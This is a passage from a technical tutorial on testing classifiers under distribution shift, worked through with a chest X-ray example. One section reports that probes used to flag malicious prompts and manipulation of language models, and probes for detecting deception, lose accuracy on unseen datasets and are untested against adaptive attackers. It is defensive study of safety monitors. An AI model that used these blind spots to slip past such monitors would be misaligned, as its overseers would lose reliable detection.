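Failure detection also needs correct labels for images from the place of use, which OOD detection often does without. A risk-coverage curve drawn from held-out images from the first three hospitals includes no errors caused by the fourth hospital's scanner. Even a curve drawn from the fourth hospital's images would go out of date if radiologists revised their criterion for pneumonia.

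## Checking accuracy on labelled data from new conditions

Before the fourth hospital supplies any images, the team can begin its generalisation checks by treating each of its own three hospitals in turn as the new one.

### Holding out whole hospitals

A random split puts images from every hospital into both the training set and the test set, so the classifier can raise its test accuracy by recognising the hospital. For example, if each hospital prints its own marker in a corner of the image and hospital A takes the sickest patients, the classifier can use hospital A's marker to predict severe illness.

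| Hospital | Normal | Pneumonia | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 85% | 5% | 10% |

A program that ignored the lungs could read the hospital's marker and answer "pneumonia" for A and "normal" for B and C. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of images, it would be right on (60 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 75% of a random test set. Answering "normal" every time would get (40 + 80 + 85) / 3 ≈ 68%, so reading the marker adds about 7 percentage points. If the program mistakes the fourth hospital's new marker for A's, it will diagnose every patient there with pneumonia. Its accuracy will then be 10% if 10% of those patients have the disease.

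A real network would combine the marker with evidence from the lungs, so the damage would be smaller and harder to notice. Cropping out the marker may not help, because a scanner's contrast and noise can also identify the hospital. The team can check whether the classifier's internal features contain this information by training a second classifier to predict the hospital from them. If it succeeds, the team would still need attribution tests to find out whether the diagnoses depend on the hospital.

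A group-held-out split removes the reward:

1. Train a classifier on hospitals A and B, and test it on all the images from C.
2. Repeat with A and then B as the held-out hospital.
3. Report the three accuracies separately, along with their mean.
4. Train the classifier for release on all three hospitals.

The groups should match the change the team expects. If the fourth hospital has a different make of scanner, the team should hold out whole makes. If the team is worried about change over time, it should split by date. Images of the same patient should always be on the same side of the split.

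Data from the held-out hospital must also not be used to choose settings. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses one set of new conditions to choose settings and another for the final test. Yu and colleagues add that pretraining can leak test data. Hospital C is not new to the network if its developers first trained it on a public collection that included images from C.

With three hospitals, the team gets only three results, each from a classifier trained on about two thirds of the data. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from the smaller training set. The team can check this by training a classifier on a random sample of the same size.

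A held-out hospital is only a stand-in for the fourth one, so the team also needs a deployment sample, which is a set of images collected before release from the place where the classifier will be used and labelled by radiologists. If the classifier gets 85% of 500 such images right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If 50 of the images show pneumonia and the classifier finds 80% of them, the margin on that figure is about 11 points.

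### The worst group as well as the mean

A classifier with an overall accuracy of 91.5% could be 93% accurate on images from fixed scanners and 63% accurate on the 5% of images that come from portable ones. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the errors that matter most would be hard to see in the overall accuracy.

For entirely new conditions, such as an unseen hospital, Koh and colleagues usually report average accuracy. When every group appears in the training data but some groups are rare, they instead report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For one of their datasets, the classifier flags toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which demographics the comments mention. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%.

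The lowest of many results is also partly due to bad luck. If the team tests ten groups of 50 images and the true accuracy is 90% in every group, the lowest observed accuracy will still be about 83% on average. The team should report the size of each group and, if possible, retest the worst one on fresh images before concluding that the weakness is real. With thousands of small groups, a percentile is steadier than the minimum. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues report the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers.

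### WILDS

Koh and colleagues built WILDS from ten datasets in which the conditions change for reasons that arise in practice. The table shows results for ordinary training on six of them.

| Task | New conditions or groups | Measure | ID result | OOD result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Another hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Other laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
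| Animals in photographs | Other cameras | Average F1 over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic comments | Demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Star ratings from reviews | Other reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |

For the last two tasks, the ID column gives the ordinary average.

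The new images may be harder to classify under any training, so a gap between two test sets does not by itself measure the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and the heads there would be harder to separate even for a model trained in that region. Where they had enough data, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the new conditions, kept the training set about the same size, and tested both models on the same images. They did this for the cell and satellite images, so those gaps are better evidence of a shift than the 22.9-point gap for tissue slides. The X-ray team could do the same with C by swapping half of its images into the training set and testing both models on the other half.

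WILDS does not measure how often new conditions reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops and left out others where a real change of place, time or user had little effect. They also tested three training methods designed to handle such changes. On the tissue slides, all three did worse than ordinary training, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%. On the toxic comments, the best of them raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average accuracy.

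These scores come from the standard networks of the time, but the datasets are still in use. Later work on the tissue slides and satellite images changed how researchers interpret such gaps.

### Controlled corruptions

Held-out hospitals show whether accuracy drops, but several things differ between hospitals at once. Corruptions change one thing at a time. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, the corruption error compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network:

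corruption error = (sum of the classifier's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a classifier's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. On clean photographs its error was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so ResNet-50 lost much of its relative advantage over AlexNet when the images were corrupted.

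Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that uses the increase in error over clean images. If corruption raises a classifier's error from 10% to 30%, and AlexNet's from 40% to 55%, the classifier's corruption error is 30/55 = 0.55, but its relative corruption error is 20/15 = 1.33. The classifier makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption increases its error more. Robustness declined from AlexNet to ResNet by the relative measure.

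Larger networks soon did much better. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a scaled-up ResNet pretrained on a far larger image collection. It correctly labelled 55.5% of the most heavily pixelated photographs, while ResNet-50 correctly labelled 19.7%. The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but OpenOOD v1.5 reused the corrupted photographs in its full-spectrum test.

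For chest X-rays, the team could vary noise, blur, contrast and exposure. Radiologists should read a sample at each severity. Once noise hides a small patch of pneumonia from them, the test no longer measures whether the classifier can cope with changes that leave the diagnosis readable. The team should also keep the test corruptions out of training. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. Good results on corruptions also do not guarantee good results at a new hospital. Koh and colleagues note that models can withstand corruptions and still fail when the source of the images changes.

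### A new test set from the same recipe

Accuracy can drop even when nobody intends to change the conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original set, with a 95% margin of sampling error of at most about 1 point.

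One suspect was the reuse of the original test images over years of development. If researchers had tuned their models to those images, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and better models lost slightly less:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For a ResNet-152 with an original accuracy of 78.3%, the formula predicts 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

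So if accuracy is a few points lower at the fourth hospital than at the first three, the cause may be a small difference in how the team selected the images rather than the scanner. For example, the team may have left out blurred images at the first three hospitals. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test reuses these images too.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had found that a model's original accuracy almost determined its new accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, after applying the probit function to both. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so the probit of 50% is 0 and the probit of 84% is about 1. It stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain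 of one point can remove half of the remaining errors. The points then fell close to a straight line:

probit(OOD accuracy) = a × probit(ID accuracy) + b

R² measures how well a line fits, with 1 being a perfect fit. It was 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet test set and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same lines as deep networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for those trained from scratch.

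Suppose the X-ray team trains 20 versions of its classifier on hospitals A and B, tests them all on C, and finds a = 0.8 and b = −0.3. For a version with an ID accuracy of 90%, the calculation is:

1. The probit of 0.90 is 1.282.
2. The line gives 0.8 × 1.282 − 0.3 = 0.726.
3. The share of a normal curve below 0.726 is 76.6%, which is the predicted accuracy at C.

The same line predicts about 65% for a version with an ID accuracy of 80%, and about 85% for one with 95%.

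This helps when the team wants to know whether a training method makes the classifier more robust or just more accurate everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy. It adds relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method brings about. Suppose the team starts from the 90% version and retrains it with random changes of contrast:

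| | ID accuracy | Predicted accuracy at C | Measured accuracy at C | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |
| After | 85% | 70.2% | 75.0% | +4.8 points |

Effective robustness improved, but relative robustness is −1.6 points, so patients at C are worse off. A useful method should improve both. Few of the 204 models in that 2020 study improved both, and none by much.

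Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

probit(ID accuracy) = (θ · μ) / (σ‖θ‖)

which is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in the direction the classifier uses. Now let the new conditions multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also push the class centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ:

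probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + β(θ · Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

With many features, a shift in a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the last term is close to zero. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, almost any linear classifier with an ID accuracy of 95% then drops to about 87.5% on the shifted data, whichever features it uses. But if the shift moves the features that a particular classifier relies on, the last term can be large and will differ between classifiers.

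### Where the line breaks

On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy does not rise linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The slides come from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Strong random alterations to the training images reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

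Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Their Gaussian model predicts this, because in that model the pattern holds only if the spread of the data keeps its shape. The X-ray team may not be able to rely on the pattern, since its problem looks more like the tissue slides than like a new sample of ImageNet.

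Higher accuracy at the training hospitals can even go with lower accuracy at a new one. Suppose a classifier relies on the lungs in some images and on the hospital marker in the others. Predictions based on the lungs are correct 85% of the time at every hospital, while those based on the marker are correct 95% of the time at the training hospitals and 40% at the new one. Relying on the marker in more images therefore raises accuracy at the training hospitals and lowers it at the new one.

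| Share of images decided by the marker | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 40% |

A team that chose among these versions by held-out accuracy would pick the worst one for the new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on the tissue slides. They took ten networks trained from different random starting points and retrained the final layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. These versions differed little in ID accuracy, so they also trained final layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features, which gave a wider range of accuracies. Across this range, OOD accuracy first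 rose with ID accuracy and then fell, and the most accurate versions for the new hospital were not the most accurate on ID data.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the falling trends, which disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets. They advise against using ID accuracy alone to choose a model or decide when to stop training. For a hospital, that means choosing a model using data from one held-out hospital and testing it on data from another.

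### Memorised labelling errors

Mistakes in the training labels can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. They corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels the relation was positive, even though the region still partly predicted the label. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that were trained on noisy labels and did not fit them all.

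To memorise a mislabelled image, a network has to use details unrelated to the class. Suppose a linear classifier gives a pneumonia image a score of 2, where anything above 0 means pneumonia, and each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.05. If new conditions shift every such feature by 1 in the direction that lowers the score, ten of them reduce it to 1.5 and the label stays the same, but a hundred reduce it to -3 and the label changes. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. When the shift points against the learned weights and the scores are not too far from 0, the chance of error grows towards 1 as the classifier uses more irrelevant features.

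In the simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and few hospitals would accept labels that bad. But a team that extracts its labels automatically from radiology reports should check how many are wrong and be suspicious if the network fits every label.

### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

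The reversals come from a conflict between the training data and the new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues describe another problem, underspecification, which occurs when the training data do not determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the networks' accuracy, with the corruptions at their highest severity.

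| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

If the accuracies on pixelated images are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 networks would differ by about 11 points. Ordinary test accuracy barely predicted which networks would do well on them.

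The same thing happened with ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the random start of their final stage of training. Their AUROCs for detecting the disease varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the classifiers were also compared on calibration, which was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data and clearly different on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but D'Amour and colleagues estimated that sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation in AUROC (p = 0.007).

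Underspecification has an encouraging side. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that a team may be able to find a more robust model without losing ID accuracy, whereas Teney and colleagues show cases where some ID accuracy has to go. Plotting the results for many models can help to tell which situation a team is in. Teney and colleagues list five patterns:

| OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy | Likely cause |
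|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift |
| Vertical line | Underspecification |
| Low, flat line | A shift too severe for anything useful to carry over |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a task that is hard to learn |
| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead under the new conditions |

Random seeds also limit what group-held-out splits can show. The three classifiers that the X-ray team tests on A, B and C have different weights from the one it will release, so the splits test the training process. Only the deployment sample tests the released classifier. If the team retrains the classifier, even with the same data and settings, it has to test the new version on that sample again.

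### Text classifiers tested on unseen sources

AI developers use classifiers to detect harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a language model. Many of these are probes, simple classifiers that take the language model's internal activations as input. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using about 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets. He compared random splits with a test that leaves out one whole dataset at a time, as the X-ray team leaves out a hospital. The AUROCs here measure how well the probes separate the two kinds of prompt.

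| Language model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. For the six datasets with an official test set, holding out the whole dataset lowered the Llama probe's accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points.

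The cause resembles the marker at hospital A. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to know the label. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset of a prompt was correct up to 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

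Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's source made the results slightly worse overall, which suggests that those directions also carry information about whether the prompt is malicious. He warns that leaving out a dataset may understate how much performance drops in deployment if the remaining datasets were built in a similar way. This test also doesn't show whether the classifier resists attackers who adapt to it.

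Two other studies look for directions in the activations that generalise better to new datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions performed nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset, but choosing those directions required labels from that dataset. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) instead derived its directions from prompts that assign the model harmful or harmless personas. Across ten datasets, probes restricted to these directions generalised better than probes trained on the raw activations.

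Ordinary text classifiers have the same problem with model selection as the tissue-slide networks. *Baszta* (2026) tested two changes to the training of a safety classifier for Polish text. Both raised the classifier's average score across categories on validation data but lowered it on OOD data and worsened calibration. Choosing by validation score would have selected the candidate that did worst on new sources.

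## Checks on unlabelled data from the place of use

The fourth hospital could export thousands of chest X-rays in a day, but its radiologists would need much longer to label them. The team can begin by testing whether the unlabelled images differ as a group from the images it already has, and by estimating how accurate the classifier will be on them. No check on unlabelled images, including these two, can reveal a revised diagnostic criterion.

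### Comparing whole samples

A detection score applies to one image at a time, so it can miss a change in the mix of images. When pneumonia becomes three times as common in winter, each X-ray may still resemble the training images. A two-sample test compares the deployment sample as a whole with held-out images from the first three hospitals. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. Testers usually conclude that the data have changed if the p-value is below 0.05.

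An X-ray has so many pixels that testers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing this, and the best overall was to use the classifier's own softmax confidences. For the X-ray classifier, the test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on both samples and record the three confidences for every image.
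2. For each class, compute the share of images whose confidence is at or below each possible value, separately for the two samples.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares. This gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
4. Conclude that the data have changed if the p-value for any of the three classes is below 0.05 / 3.

Dividing by 3 allows for the three chances of a false alarm. Suppose 88% of the old images and 82% of the new ones have a pneumonia confidence of at most 0.5, and the gap is no larger at any other threshold. The statistic is then 0.06. With 200 images in each sample, the gap would have to exceed about 0.155 to be significant, so the team would not detect a change. With 2,000 in each, the limit is about 0.049, and the team would conclude that the data have changed.

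Another option is a domain classifier, a second network trained to tell old images from new ones. The team trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If the two samples come from the same distribution, it should do no better than chance. With 200 test images, half from each source, it has to classify at least 115 correctly for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The team can also look at the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new hospital, which often show what has changed.

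Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, using simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected.

| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidences | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
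| Old and new images, using a domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The exact percentages depend on the mix of shifts Rabanser and colleagues chose. Even with 10,000 images, comparing confidences detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. When they altered only 10% of the new images, it detected 25% of the shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. They suggest outlier detection for shifts that affect few images. A few knee X-rays among thousands of chest X-rays would hardly change the curves, so the hospital still needs a detection score for individual images.

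### Significant but harmless differences

A significant difference shows that the two samples probably come from different distributions, but not that the classifier makes more mistakes on the new one. Rabanser and colleagues split a set of object photographs by viewing angle, with angles below 180° as the old data and the rest as the new. The test detected the change easily, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

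With enough images, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With 20,000 X-rays in each sample, a gap of about 0.015 is significant, and a slightly brighter scanner could easily cause one. A serious problem can also produce only a small change in the sample as a whole, for example if the classifier fails badly on the 5% of images that come from portable scanners.

To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling only the images that the domain classifier most confidently calls new. In their experiments, a good approximation of the true accuracy needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the whole sample. However, the selected images are the least typical. Suppose the classifier gets 70% right on portable-scanner images, which make up a fifth of the sample, and 92% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87.6%, but if all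 the selected images come from portable scanners, the team will measure 70%. The method is good for finding problems, but the team needs a random selection to measure accuracy.

### Average thresholded confidence

If the classifier were calibrated at the fourth hospital, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and the team would need no labels. But a classifier that is calibrated on old data often becomes overconfident on new data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple alternative called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labelled validation images from the old hospitals to choose a threshold t:

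share of validation images with confidence below t = share of validation images labelled wrongly

estimated accuracy = share of new images with confidence of at least t

Suppose the team has ten validation images and ten new ones, with these confidences:

| Sample | Confidences, from highest to lowest | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.64, 0.52 | 2 |
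| New | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.87, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.49 | 4 |

The classifier mislabels two of the validation images, so the team sets the threshold at 0.70, which leaves two validation confidences below it. Four of the new images have confidences below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The average confidence on the new images is 0.76, which would suggest an accuracy of 76%. A third method, difference of confidences, starts from the validation accuracy of 80% and subtracts the drop in average confidence, from 0.84 to 0.76, to get 72%.

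The two validation images below the threshold may not be the two that the classifier mislabelled. If it mislabelled the images at 0.88 and 0.52, ATC counts the one at 0.88 as right and the correctly labelled image at 0.64 as wrong. These two errors cancel, and the estimate for the fourth hospital relies on such errors cancelling there too.

Garg and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The table shows results after temperature scaling, for a version of ATC that scores each input by how concentrated its confidences are across all classes instead of by its highest confidence.

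| Test data | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Toxic comments from WILDS | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 classes, new varieties | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of non-living things, new varieties | 29.9 | 18.3 |

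ATC's error was smaller than that of average confidence in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large to base a release decision on. The worst results came from new varieties of known classes. A hospital might have the same problem if its patients had a form of pneumonia that was missing from the training images.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a small artificial problem with one reliable feature and one shortcut. In this problem, ATC estimates accuracy correctly when the only change is in the link between the shortcut and the label, but it can overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data.

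### The same images, different accuracies

Every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to the kinds of validation images that are more common at the new hospital, then computes the weighted accuracy. If the classifier gets 70% right on portable-scanner images and 94% on the others, and 40% of the new images come from portable scanners, the estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 94 = 84.4%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, this relies on P(Y|X) staying the same, an assumption common to most such methods.

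In the earlier hazy-patch calculation, 70% of patients are normal, 10% have pneumonia and 20% have another finding. The patch appears in 7.5% of images, and 47% of those come from normal patients. In winter, when 50% of patients are normal and 30% have pneumonia, the patch appears in 12.5% of images, and only 20% of those come from normal patients. Suppose the classifier labels every image with a patch "normal" and the team sees the share of such images rise to 12.5%. The classifier is right on 47% of them if the change is a covariate shift, but on only 20% if it is a label shift. When the patch is the only information in the image, the team can't tell from unlabelled images which shift has happened, because the images are the same in both cases.

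Garg and colleagues prove that no method can give the right answer for both kinds of shift. The team therefore has to use what it knows about the hospital, such as the season or a recent change of scanner, to decide which shift is plausible. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, also recommends stating the assumed shift first. If the team cannot justify any assumption, it has to label some images from the place of use.

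Some estimators of accuracy use optimal transport, which measures how much one distribution must change to become another, to compare the labels a classifier predicts on new data with the known mix of labels in older data. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), an estimate of this kind was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted labels, and most of its errors were below 10 percentage points. But this comparison makes sense only if the true mix of labels has stayed about the same. For a classifier that detects pneumonia, a real rise in cases in winter could lower the estimate even if accuracy had not changed.

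### Agreement on the line

The line that Miller and colleagues found between ID and OOD accuracy would also give an estimate, but fitting it requires labels from the new hospital. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same label. Agreement can be computed without knowing the correct labels. Across more than 20 benchmarks, they found that when accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

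The simplest way to use this for the X-ray classifier is:

1. Train 20 versions of the classifier, which gives 190 pairs.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on held-out images and on the unlabelled images from the fourth hospital, and apply the probit function to both.
3. Fit a line, and stop if the points do not lie close to it.
4. Apply the line to the held-out accuracy of the version to be released.

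If the slope is 0.85 and the intercept is −0.2, a held-out accuracy of 91.5% gives an estimate of about 83% at the fourth hospital.

The table shows how closely the lines matched on five of the benchmarks. CIFAR-10.2 is a newly collected version of CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
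| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Where the lines held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. On the wildlife photographs and tissue slides, the R² for agreement was low, which a team could have found without labels and taken as a reason not to trust the estimate. But a good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Both lines fit almost perfectly on CIFAR-10.2, yet for a network with an ID accuracy of 95%, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of 83.5% and the agreement line gives 87.6%.

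The slopes also match only for neural networks. For random forests and other older methods, the agreement line differed from the accuracy line, and nobody has fully explained why. Shared mistakes are a risk, as they are for ensembles. If all 20 versions rely on the hospital marker, they could agree on nearly every image and be wrong on most of them.

### ODP-Bench

Earlier tests of these methods mostly used variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

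| Test images | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW satellite images | Years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | Cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
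| Camelyon17 tissue slides | Hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally not on the variety of natural shifts. The exceptions suggest that the kind of change matters more than whether it is synthetic. Nine methods were effective on NICO++, where the backgrounds change but the link between image and label stays fairly stable. Only two were effective on TinyImageNet-C, although its corruptions are synthetic. ATC and agreement were among the best methods, effective on 19 and 20 of the 29 datasets respectively, but they failed on both medical datasets in the table.

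Estimates can be inaccurate even when their rank correlation with the true accuracies is high. If three models have true accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40% and a method estimates 90%, 80% and 70%, the correlation is 1, but every estimate is 30 percentage points too high. The hospital could use such a method to choose between models, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

The CheXpert test is also narrower than the check the hospital needs. It contains only X-rays of women who are ill, the group Yu and colleagues chose as the hardest. Every image has the same correct label, so a model's accuracy is the share of these women it labels as ill. A sample from a hospital would include healthy patients too. But the result is still a reason not to use these methods to check accuracy for one vulnerable group.

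Shortcuts are the likely cause of the failures on such groups. In one collection of portraits, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, and networks label blond men as not blond, so accuracy drops while confidence stays high. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single classes from another collection that had no strong shortcut, and the methods' average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. The shortcut explanation conflicts with the artificial problem in which ATC coped perfectly with a changed shortcut, but that problem had a reliable feature that separated the classes completely, which a hospital cannot count on.

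### The suitability filter

A hospital may not need an exact estimate if it can establish that accuracy has not fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a test for this. The team first chooses a margin m, the largest drop in accuracy it will accept. The filter then returns "suitable" if the evidence is strong enough that the drop is no larger than m, and "inconclusive" otherwise. It works as follows:

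1. For one set of labelled images from the old hospitals, compute 12 signals from the classifier's output. They include the highest confidence, the largest logit, the energy and the difference between the two largest logits.
2. Fit a logistic regression that uses these signals to predict the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly.
3. Compute this probability for a second set of old images and for the unlabelled images from the new hospital.
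4. Compare the two averages with a non-inferiority test.

A two-sample test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so a team that collects too few images may see no difference and feel reassured. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new accuracy is too low, and a team with too few images gets "inconclusive". With p as the average estimated probability of a correct label, s as its standard deviation and n as the number of images, the test statistic is

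t = (p_new + m − p_old) / √(s²_old / n_old + s²_new / n_new)

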